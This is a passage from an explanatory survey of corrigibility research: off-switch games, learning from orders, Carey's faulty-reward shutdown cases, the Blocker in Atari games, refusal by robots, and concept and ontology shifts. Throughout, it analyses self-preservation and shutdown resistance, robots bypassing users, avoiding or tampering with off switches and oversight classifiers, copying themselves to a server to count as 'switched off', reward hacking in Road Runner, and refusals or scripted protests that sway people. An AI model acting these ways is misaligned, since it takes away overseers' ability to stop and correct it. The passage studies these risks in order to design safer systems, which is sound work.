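Russell's main reply, quoted in the 2022 essay, is that this objection describes a different kind of robot from the one he proposes. His robot starts with a wide range of possible human wishes and gradually narrows it. While it can still learn, it acts cautiously and asks for permission. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero, for example by assuming that people want the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colours. He regards such a robot as one with a fixed goal, which everyone already agrees would resist being switched off.

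Russell also treats staying switched on to gather information as a plan like any other. If staying on might do harm, for example because the robot is blocking train tracks while it watches, the robot isn't certain that people would allow it and does better to ask. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it.

This works for the warehouse robot as long as its model of the operator is right. If she knew that the robot could find out the right order and achieve 9 points, she would not switch it off and settle for 7. If she presses the switch anyway, a robot that trusts her judgement should conclude that she can achieve more with it off than with it on. Resisting looks better to the robot only if she doesn't know about the option, misjudges it, or wants something the robot has never considered.

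Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of finding it, which can happen well before it is certain. He worried more about the rule by which the robot learns what people want. If designers knew a rule that reliably led to the right answer, they could let the robot act on what it learned and would not need to correct it. But a robot that is unsure what people want doesn't therefore doubt its rule for finding out. If the rule contains a mistake, the robot will resist attempts to fix it, because by its present rule the repaired version would pursue the wrong goal.

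Russell thought a small mistake in the robot's goal might be tolerable. He suggested that a robot whose goal differed from the true one by 0.1% would still achieve at least 99.9% of what people want, and probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that any rule people currently know how to write would lead to an average estimate so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

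Russell's figure measures the mistake by its results, so a small mistake is harmless by definition. Yudkowsky worries about rules that look nearly right but produce very different results when a powerful machine follows them. The off-switch theorem doesn't show which kind of mistake designers are likely to make. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), the robot's willingness to defer likewise depends on how well calibrated its uncertainty is and on where else it can get the same information.

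*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead treats deferring to the operator and keeping the off switch working as separate values that outrank the robot's task. The robot waits for the operator even when acting immediately has a higher expected reward, so it doesn't stop deferring as it becomes more confident. But Nayebi also proves that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent. For example, a car that always ranked obedience above its task would stop even when the toddler told it to.

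## When the robot's model of people is wrong

A robot that is unsure what people want may or may not defer to its operator, depending on its model of her. That model includes a list of things she might care about, a probability for each combination of wishes, and assumptions about how often she errs and what she can see. Designers have to supply all of this and can get any of it wrong. The model is misspecified if the robot could not correct the mistake within it, however much data it received. A robot with a misspecified model may keep learning from the operator's orders and still ignore the most important ones.

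### Learning from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single decision of the off-switch game with a series of orders. At each step the operator, who is again noisily rational, orders an action. As in other assistance games, the operator and robot share a reward whose parameters, θ, only the operator knows. Here the reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as its speed and how gently it treats the boxes, and θ is the set of weights. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and takes the action that scores best under its estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

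Suppose the warehouse robot can carry each box either quickly or gently. The operator always prefers one of the two, and the robot starts without knowing which. It scores 1 point for each box it carries the right way and 0 otherwise. If she orders the right way 80% of the time, a robot that always obeys averages 0.8 points per box. A robot that follows the majority of her orders so far averages about 0.90 on the third box and 0.98 on the ninth. By then it has almost always identified her preference, so it disobeys her on about one box in five, when she orders the wrong way.

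Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the robot's model is correct. A robot that acts on the average value of θ under its beliefs earns at least as much, on average, as one that always obeys. It follows every order only if the operator never makes a mistake, and in the long run it obeys only when her order is the best one. The robot can therefore gain more by disobeying an operator who errs often, but it takes longer to learn what she wants. If she were right only 60% of the time, the robot's lead over an obedient one could eventually reach 0.4 points per box, compared with 0.2 for the more accurate operator. By the ninth box, however, its lead would be only 0.13, compared with 0.18.

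### How the estimate affects obedience

Acting on the average is the best policy when the model is right, but finding that average can take a great deal of computation in complex settings. Milli and colleagues compare it with two methods that need less. One uses the most probable value of θ. The other, maximum likelihood, ignores the robot's prior beliefs and uses the value of θ that makes the operator's orders most probable.

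The choice of method matters most at the beginning. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the operator wants speed, and her first order is to carry a box gently. If her orders match what she wants 80% of the time, the probability that she prefers gentle handling rises to 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. A robot that acts on the average still carries the box quickly. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys, because her order is more probable if she wants gentle handling.

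In general, if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would obey the first order, a maximum-likelihood robot would obey it too. It refuses a first order only when the ordered action is not the best one for any value of θ. Suppose the robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model assumes that the value of a trip rises or falls in proportion to speed. Medium speed is then never the best choice, so the robot will not drive at that speed however often the operator orders it to.

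Maximum likelihood is also less sensitive to a wrong assumption about how often the operator errs. A robot that acts on the average would obey the first order if it assumed she was right 95% of the time, because it would then put the probability that she wants gentle handling at 68%. If it assumed 80%, it would not obey. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys in both cases. Milli and colleagues conclude that the theoretically optimal method may be the worse choice when the model is likely to be wrong. However, a maximum-likelihood robot also ignores correct prior knowledge. If nine operators in ten want speed, obeying the first order is a mistake 69% of the time.

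### What the model leaves out

In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a choice of ten actions at each step. They drew each action's ten features, and the operator's weights on those features, at random from bell curves. They set β, which measures the operator's unreliability, to 2, so that she ordered the best of the ten actions about half the time. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features earned more than an obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. It also obeyed less over time, until it followed only orders to take the best action.

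They then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list, and still earned more reward than an obedient robot. When features were missing, it obeyed less often than it should have, and could earn less reward than if it had always obeyed.

Suppose the operator also cares about noise, because people sleep next door, but the robot's model includes only speed and gentleness. At night she orders it to take the longer route. That route is slower and no gentler, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the shorter one. More orders don't help, because no combination of weights on speed and gentleness reproduces what she wants. If the model instead has an extra feature she doesn't care about, such as the colour of the boxes, the robot can interpret more of her orders as sensible,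 and it gradually learns that colour doesn't matter.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result persistent misalignment, because a robot with an incomplete model never stops taking some actions that are worse than they need to be. He also studies a person who doesn't yet know which of several options she likes best. She and the robot can do as well as possible if she encodes what she has found out so far in her choices. But the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes those choices differently from how she meant them, so it also needs a correct model of how she communicates.

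Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each order separately, it also finds the weights that make that order most probable and checks whether it would have obeyed with those weights. With ten actions and ten features, practically every action is best for some set of weights, so the robot should find that it would have obeyed every time. With fewer features, more of the orders are not best for any weights. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is below 100% by more than a small margin, the robot obeys all later orders. With a margin of 5%, one order among the ten that it would have disobeyed is enough to trigger this.

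In the simulations, a robot with this test earned more than one without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. However, every simulated order depended on all the features. If the warehouse robot received its first ten orders during the day, when nobody minds the noise, it would pass the test and then ignore the operator at night.

### A plus sign where there should be a minus

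Carey asks what happens when the error is in the robot's own reward function. His examples are small games that can be set in the warehouse. The robot can clear an aisle by throwing away the unlabelled boxes there, or do a safe job worth 1 point. Clearing the aisle is worth 2 points if the operator doesn't need the boxes and −50 if she does, with both cases equally likely. The correct reward for clearing is therefore 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 if she needs the boxes and 0 if she doesn't. In one robot out of ten, the function has a plus sign instead of the minus.

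The faulty robot values clearing the aisle at either 2 or 54, so it prefers clearing the aisle to the safe job whatever θ is. If the operator orders the safe job, the robot can explain her order only as one of the rare mistakes it expects from her, so it learns nothing from the order and throws the boxes away. Even with the best possible results in the other cases, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

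Carey then adds an off switch, which stops the robot before it does any damage, and varies how the switch works. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to the operator.

| What the designers add | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown order that the robot weighs like any other | Ignores it | Negative |
| Code that forces the robot to obey a shutdown order | Stops | 1.45 |
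| The same code, but the robot can avoid the place where the order works | Avoids that place | Negative |
| The same, plus 100 points for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the error | 0 |
| The same, but with compensation for lost reward, and avoiding the switch loses 0.01 | Lets itself be stopped | Positive |
| The same compensation, but avoiding the switch gains 0.01 | Avoids the switch | Negative |

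With forced shutdown, the operator can have the aisle cleared when she doesn't need the boxes. When she needs them, she orders the safe job and shuts down any robot that starts clearing the aisle anyway. This earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45 on average. Carey's own figure of 0.9 is for a simpler strategy, in which she orders the safe job and then a shutdown whether or not she needs the boxes.

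The last two rows apply a simple version of utility indifference. A robot might gain the extra 0.01 by using the switch's parts for something else, so a trivial change in circumstances determines whether the operator can stop it. Carey also considers keeping the robot exactly indifferent at every moment and letting the operator break the tie. But the robot would then defer to the operator whenever it had the option of shutting down, so there would be no point in letting it decide anything.

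Carey chose the numbers so that the game would have a negative value. If only one robot in a hundred had the faulty function, the game without a switch would be worth about 1.2 points on average, but a faulty robot would be no more likely to obey.

The ten-order test might catch this error, because the faulty robot cannot account for an order to do the safe job. Carey describes another error that the test would miss. Suppose the robot's software has one entry for both setting a box down on the floor and dropping it. The operator always orders the robot to set boxes down, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After the ten orders, it drops every box. If the software confused shutting down with another action in the same way, the robot could pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

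Designers could rule out every such error only by making the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey considers this intractable, because nobody can compute with all possible worlds and all possible values, and every shortcut could introduce a mistake. People need a shutdown button when the other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the reward function, the prior beliefs and the action categories all being right. He recommends one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify its code, that checks for shutdown commands and overrides the robot's actions. Even if much of its other software is wrong, the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it.

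The table supports the first part of this recommendation. Forced shutdown works even when the reward function is faulty, until the robot finds a way round it. But verifying the module's code doesn't verify the robot's incentives, which come from the parts that may be faulty. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe a system that meets all his conditions, but he doesn't describe one.

### When the operator sees only part of the situation

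The off-switch theorem assumes that the operator knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have reason not to defer to the operator, even if the operator is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal.

In one example, a software assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on only one of two versions of her operating system. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of her version and the code's version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

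| The user's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result over all four cases is 1. But the assistant can do better by running the older code without asking and asking only about the newer code. The four results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. The assistant bypasses the user because it knows that the older code does little harm when it fails, and she cannot tell this.

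If either the user or the assistant has all the information the other has, that one can safely make every decision. Garber and colleagues show that when neither does, the assistant can defer less as the user learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number, and the average result is 1. When she can see the whole number, the assistant asks about only one type of code and runs the other, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra information makes her answers about one type of code more useful, so it is best for the assistant to ask only about that type. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

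Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her, and if she can tell it everything, it never needs to ask. When they can exchange only a few messages, allowing more never lowers the average result, but it can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

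The assistant bypasses the user only when that gives her a better result on average, but Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs used to calculate this may not include everything she cares about. In the example, if a failed run on version 2.0 actually lost her 5 points instead of 1, running the older code without asking would lose 1 point on average instead of gaining 1. The decision to bypass her is therefore reliable only if the assistant's figures for what she wants are accurate. The results also assume that there is a single decision, that answering the assistant doesn't reduce the payoff and, in most cases, that the user and the assistant follow the best joint plan. Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like these arise in practice.

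A robot may also fail to ask because it correctly predicts that the operator will give the wrong answer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf with a fast grasp. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will fall, but the operator cannot see this from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 on a sound rack and −840 on a damaged one. The operator puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100. The robot gains nothing by asking somebody who will approve anyway, so it carries out the grasp and the stack falls.

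The operator would step in if she thought the chance of damage was above about 34%. If she knew that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the grasp. Tong calculates that the result would then be 96 points better on average than with a robot that never asks. She might learn to take the robot's questions seriously over repeated rounds, but Tong analyses this only partially.

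*The Oversight Game* gives a robot the same choice between acting and asking, but the robot learns from its rewards when to ask and needs no built-in uncertainty about what people want. The designers have one fewer assumption to get right, but they rely more on the rewards. In Tong's model, the robot also cannot decline the grasp by itself, although it knows the stack will fall.

### Orders a robot should refuse

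Some researchers in human-robot interaction think robots should be able to decline. People give careless, mistaken or malicious orders, and a robot that carries them all out will do harm. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should be able to answer before it accepts an order:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do this now, given its other goals?
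4. Does its social role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Would doing this violate any norm?

They programmed part of this into a small humanoid robot. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and no rule permits it to refrain. It accepts most orders from an ordinary supervisor, but certain reserved ones only from an administrator. It may refuse anything that could harm an agent, including itself. In a demonstration, the robot stood at the edge of a table and a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and explained why. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted this as an exception to the rule and walked off the edge.

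Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, gives higher-stakes examples, such as an order to lift a knife and walk forward when a chef is standing in the way. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz imagine a robot looking after an elderly woman in a park. She falls asleep, a prankster orders the robot to fetch him a pizza, and it leaves her unattended. They admit their own robot was credulous, since anyone could have promised to catch it and then let it fall.

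Unlike Milli's robot, theirs doesn't estimate anybody's preferences, so it cannot become overconfident about what the operator wants. But it recognises only the dangers for which somebody has written a rule. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that the robot reverses the order of two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics by putting its own safety above obedience. If designers described a shutdown as harm to the robot, the rule that let it refuse to walk off the table would also let it refuse to be switched off.

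A refusal can also influence people without giving them any useful information. Briggs and Scheutz had volunteers order a robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it claimed to have built. When the robot obeyed without complaint, every volunteer had it knock that tower down. When it protested and made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. The protest was scripted, and knocking the tower down would have done no harm. A robot that protested the same way against being switched off might be just as persuasive. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that designers need to consider how a robot phrases a refusal as well as when it refuses.

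*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) revives the argument with the example of guide dogs, which trainers teach to disobey an order to step in front of a car. A robot guide would need to keep track of its standing goals, work out what its handler currently wants, infer how she plans to get it, check that plan against both sets of goals, and then suggest an alternative or refuse. Checking the plan lets it act earlier than a robot that examines one order at a time. If the next turn is safe but the route leads to a dangerous crossing, the guide can suggest another route straight away.

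Mirsky also argues that research should start with robots that fully share their users' goals, that designers should define clearly where a robot may act by itself, and that people should keep ultimate control. Starting with fully shared goals assumes that the errors Milli and Carey studied are absent. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit a robot's ability to disobey and make it override its own safeguards.

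### What a refusal requires the robot to know

A robot needs to know only about itself to refuse a task that it doesn't know how to do, or that it can't do because its arm is broken. To refuse the prankster in the park, it must also recognise who is speaking and what authority that person has.

To refuse an order because it would do harm, a robot must predict what will happen if it obeys. Scheutz gives the example of a child who tells a robot to throw a ball. The order is harmless in a game of catch, but dangerous if the ball will fly through a window into a busy street. If the child plans to duck so that the ball goes out of the window, the robot must also understand the child's intentions. Milli's robot needs to know even more, because it overrides orders that would do no obvious harm. Its list of what the operator cares about must leave nothing out. Garber's assistant must also know what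 the user can see and how she will answer.

Most of the orders that Briggs, Scheutz and Mirsky want robots to refuse are orders to do something. If the robot at the table's edge sees danger where there is none, it stands still and the person has to ask again. If a robot wrongly refuses to stop, it keeps doing whatever alarmed the operator. Designers can therefore let a robot refuse to act even when its evidence for refusing is fairly weak, and still require it to obey every order to stop.

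This rule doesn't cover every case, because stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a heavy box above somebody's head. In Mirsky's most ambitious example, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence meant to contain it to carry explosives away from a fire. The robot would have to be right about the fire, the explosives and whoever is on the other side of the fence, with no time for anyone to check.

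## Methods that rely on a learned category of harm

Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused to walk off a table because its program included a rule that let it refuse. Nobody can write a rule for every accident in a warehouse, but a person watching a robot can often tell when an accident is about to happen. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses such judgements as training data. A person blocks the robot's dangerous actions for a few hours, and a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) learns from her decisions and then takes over the blocking.

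### Blocking by hand, then by machine

Saunders and colleagues wanted a robot to learn a task without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that the overseer would not accept even at the start of training. For a car that is still learning, driving slowly is acceptable but hitting a pedestrian is not. Penalties alone can't achieve this with a model-free robot. *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) gives the example of a car penalized for running people over, which would have to hit somebody before it could learn from the penalty.

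In their method, the overseer stands between the robot and its surroundings:

1. The robot proposes an action.
2. If the action looks catastrophic to her, she sends a safe one instead and replaces the reward with a penalty.
3. The software stores the situation, the proposed action and whether she blocked it.

The classifier, which Saunders and colleagues call the Blocker, trains on these records. Once it performs well on records kept out of its training, it permanently replaces the overseer. It scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold very low at first, so that the Blocker also stops many harmless actions, and then raise it until the robot can learn its task.

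In Saunders and colleagues' method, the robot is supposed to learn from being interrupted, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn nothing from interruptions. The penalty counts against the action the robot proposed, and the robot doesn't need a model of the overseer or her reasons for objecting. The method works with Q-learning, policy gradients or a model-based learner, because only the Blocker has to recognise catastrophes. The Blocker has to predict them from an image and a proposed action, and it has to be right almost every time.

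### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on video games, where they defined certain events as catastrophic. Two of them took turns as overseer. The overseer watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, and the robot then played at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours under the Blocker.

| Game | What counts as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
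| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | About one in 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, the robots caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker did not slow learning, and robots trained with it scored better than robots that received the penalties but could still carry out the catastrophic actions.

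The robots that received only penalties never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the robot could win in a game, so it had no reason to enter the forbidden zone. To find out why such robots still entered it, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong robot tried to enter the zone while the Blocker was stopping it. They varied whether the robot was still learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

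| Still learning? | How the robot chooses | Attempts per game |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Partly by chance | 0.012 |
| Yes | Always the most probable action | 0.079 |
| No | Partly by chance | 0.003 |
| No | Always the most probable action | 0 |

Removing randomness from the robot's actions didn't help while it was still learning, so exploration can't be the main cause. Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new experience. A robot that stays away from the zone stops receiving examples of what happens there, and updates about the rest of the game gradually overwrite what it knew about the zone. The probability that the trained robot would choose a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A table of Q-values doesn't have this problem, because an entry changes only when the robot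 revisits it. Forgetting is a good reason to keep the Blocker permanently for a robot with a neural network.

The Pong Blocker also worked on robots it had not trained with. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. The robot's goal made no difference, because the Blocker only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

### Why Road Runner went badly

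In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and dies if the coyote touches him. Earlier researchers had noticed that programs sometimes learn to die in this game. Dying at the right moment lets a program repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

The first Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the robot found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The training images contained nothing much like this, and the Blocker did not block it. Deaths rose to 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for a robot with no oversight.

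The robot explored at random, without trying to deceive the Blocker. When an unusual death got past the Blocker and earned points, learning made that death more likely. A classifier's error rate on test images is therefore a poor guide to how safe the robot will be. Suppose a Blocker misses one in every thousand kinds of catastrophic action. If the robot tries them at random, the Blocker stops 99.9% of its attempts. But if the missed action also earns points, the robot will repeat it, and the Blocker will then stop almost none of its attempts.

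Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the human overseer's labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, then trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame. Part of the failure was therefore human error that could be quickly fixed. The remaining rate would still be intolerable outside a game. A warehouse robot that made ten decisions a second and failed this often would have an accident about every 17 minutes.

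The catastrophes in all three games could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill beyond noticing an immediate threat, such as the approaching coyote. Many warehouse accidents are similar, since braking stops a robot that is about to hit somebody. Damage to an off switch has to be prevented earlier. If the robot crushes the cable behind the switch on Monday, nothing bad happens until somebody presses the switch on Thursday, and by then no replacement action can help. The overseer would have to recognise the danger in a movement that looks like ordinary stacking.

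The penalty could also give the robot a reason to tamper with the Blocker. No action in an Atari game can do this, but in a warehouse, unplugging the computer that runs the Blocker might end the penalties. The robot has little to gain from unplugging it if it can do its job just as well without the blocked actions, but a lot to gain if those actions earn reward, as dying did in Road Runner. In that case, the only protection is that the Blocker also counts unplugging its computer as a catastrophe.

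### The hours of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time by multiplying the seconds she needs per observation (0.8 for Pong), the number of observations for each catastrophic one (166), and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (120). The total for Pong is about 4.4 hours.

The overseer finished so quickly because an untrained robot constantly tries to enter the forbidden zone. Once the Pong robot had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If she had started with a robot that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. A safer robot therefore makes the Blocker harder to train. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, a learning program might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms. Watching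 that many frames would take a person at least a year.

One remedy *Trial without Error* suggests is to call the overseer only when the robot approaches an unfamiliar situation. The program that decides when to call her must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the Blocker's own task. The paper also suggests robots that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulation, and model-based robots that can predict a catastrophe they have never caused. *Parenting* combines human blocking with supervised learning from people's preferences in a grid world, so that the robot doesn't have to learn its task by unsafe trial and error.

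Engineers who train physical robots still rely on people to intervene. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, including one called RLIF that treats the start of every intervention as a negative reward. In most of them, a person has to watch the robot, decide when to take over and choose the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these tasks to a learned program, which also decides when to return control, with a person still able to take over as a backup. The program keeps learning alongside the robot, so unlike the fixed Blocker in Road Runner, it could in principle adapt when the robot finds a new way to fail.

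### Would a machine form the same concepts?

The Road Runner Blocker learned which images usually come before a death, which wasn't quite the same as learning what it is to lose a life. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, asked in 2015 whether engineers could build machines that form concepts the way people do. MIRI's announcement of his paper, *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, names well-being and rights as concepts that a machine may need and that nobody can define formally. In the online discussion *My new paper*, Sotala explains that a machine built to learn such a concept by itself could do so without a list of criteria for what falls under it. A commenter compares this to teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it.

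Sotala hypothesises that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, and that a machine using similar ones could arrive at similar concepts. Part of his evidence is a brain-scan study by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), who showed people pictures of tools and dwellings and the written words for them. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity that the words produced in all but one participant, then used it to identify which category of picture the remaining person was looking at from that person's brain activity. This worked reliably for 8 of 12 participants, so people of similar background seem to organise these concepts in similar ways.

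Programs trained to tell valid sentences from invalid ones represent each word as a long list of numbers. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although nobody programmed this in. But, as Sotala concedes, people wrote the sentences, so the programs may simply have learned a human way of organising the world. A robot that learned from its own sensors might organise it differently.

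Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, also considers a stronger idea, that any given task and data have one best organisation, which every good learner will approach. He admits that people and machines would then share concepts only if the same organisation were best for both brain cells and digital computers, which he thinks is probably not literally true, and if the brain were close to that organisation. The brain seems to be close when it combines sight and touch to judge an object, but he expects it to do worse at evolutionarily recent tasks, such as abstract mathematics. A commenter replied that the visual cortex and many image-recognition programs learn the same kind of filter as their first step. That supports the idea for the early stages of vision, but a concept of harm is far more abstract.

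Sotala proposed a test of the hypothesis. Researchers would record a person's brain activity and a machine's internal activity for the same concepts, and check whether the two are arranged similarly enough to translate one into the other. If a machine built on the brain's rules failed, that would count against the hypothesis. Even a machine that passed would be a problem for control if it classified ordinary cases as people do but unusual cases differently.

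MIRI's summary lists reasons to expect such disagreements. Human thought depends on having a human body, evolution has shaped it, and people settle many concepts socially. These factors matter more for "harm" and "switched off" than for "banana", because what counts as harm depends on what people need and have agreed on. The hypothesis is therefore best supported for concepts like "banana", which are the least important for control.

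Later work has not settled the matter. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, describes a $20,000 project to apply deep learning to the concepts in which people express moral values. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines the common belief that neural networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks, and concludes only that they may develop them.

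### When the robot's picture of the world changes

A robot that starts with the right concept can still lose it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, and which then replaces that model with a better one. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the goal would no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Nate Soares raised the same worry in 2015.

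A Q-learner like Riedl's avoids this crisis because its goal is defined by a reward signal, which stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent may tamper with the signal instead of bringing about what the designers want.

He proposes translating the goal into the new model. His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another map back, such that each model can stand in for the other when predicting where a move leads and what the agent will see. It starts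 with random maps, keeps small changes that improve the match, and often gets stuck on a poor solution. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| Cell in the new corridor | Corresponding cell in the old one |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Each new cell has the average value of the old cells it corresponds to. The right-hand end therefore has value 1 and every other cell has value 0, as most people would expect.

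This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right-hand end. If its goal had been the third cell, the same map would give the middle of the new corridor a value of about 0.5 and the fourth cell a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth cell. That is correct only if its designers meant "next to the right-hand end" rather than "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so the designers did not need to say which they meant, and nothing in the two models determines which is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally feasible for large models.

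### What counts as switched off

The same ambiguity affects the off switch. In every example of "switched off" that the warehouse robot has seen, its motors stopped, its status light went out and its program ended. Because these always happened together, the robot could have learned any one of them as the meaning of "switched off".

Suppose the robot later learns that programs can run on other machines. Its new model includes a situation the old one lacked, in which its body stands still in the aisle while a copy of its program works on a server. De Blanc's method, which maps between the two models by matching what the robot's sensors would report, would probably count this as "switched off", because the motors are still and the light is out. After a press, a compensated robot receives a reward for being switched off, and it would receive the full reward even if a copy were still running.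 If the copy helped with the robot's normal task even slightly, the robot would have a reason to make one before anybody pressed the button.

A remote process raises the same difficulty, even when nothing is copied. If the robot has hired a cloud service to schedule tomorrow's deliveries, and the service keeps sending orders to other machines after the robot stops, it is unclear whether the robot is off. Training examples from a single robot in a single building do not cover this case.

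A blocked cable tests a different concept, interfering with the switch. The training examples might show the robot covering the button or pushing the operator's hand away. Placing a heavy box on the cable behind the wall resembles neither, and if the Blocker was trained on camera images, those images would show a robot putting down a box. More images of the same kind wouldn't help, since the harmless and harmful placements look identical from the aisle, and the Blocker would need information about where the cable runs to tell them apart.

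People's concepts can also fail to settle new cases. In one of his later posts, Sotala uses land ownership to show how a new dimension can leave an old boundary undefined. Landowners had no need to say how far up their property went until the invention of aircraft forced courts to decide. His *Concept Safety* series (2019) treats concepts as tools for achieving what people value. On this view, whether a robot with a running copy is "off" depends on why people want an off switch. They want it to end the robot's influence on events, so the copy has to stop too. A robot could extend the concept in this way only if it knew the concept's purpose, so it would still face the problem of learning what people want.

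Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, gives the examples of extending "mass" to a world that turns out to obey special relativity and "hot dog" to a new combination of sausage and bread. Another approach is for the robot to ask when it notices that a case is unclear. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on MIRI's research plans, includes edge cases that still satisfy a goal in its list of six problems with highly capable systems. It also discusses learners that must either answer correctly or report uncertainty.

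Such a learner might have detected the trick in Road Runner, because a player at the top of the screen looked unlike anything in the training images. It would have more trouble with the copy on the server, because a camera in the aisle would record the same images as in an ordinary shutdown, and nothing would prompt the robot to ask.

### Robots that follow written rules

Language models learn from text full of examples of how people use words like "harm". A robot controlled by such a model may therefore start with something close to the human category of harm. Its designers can also add written rules, often called a constitution, to its instructions.

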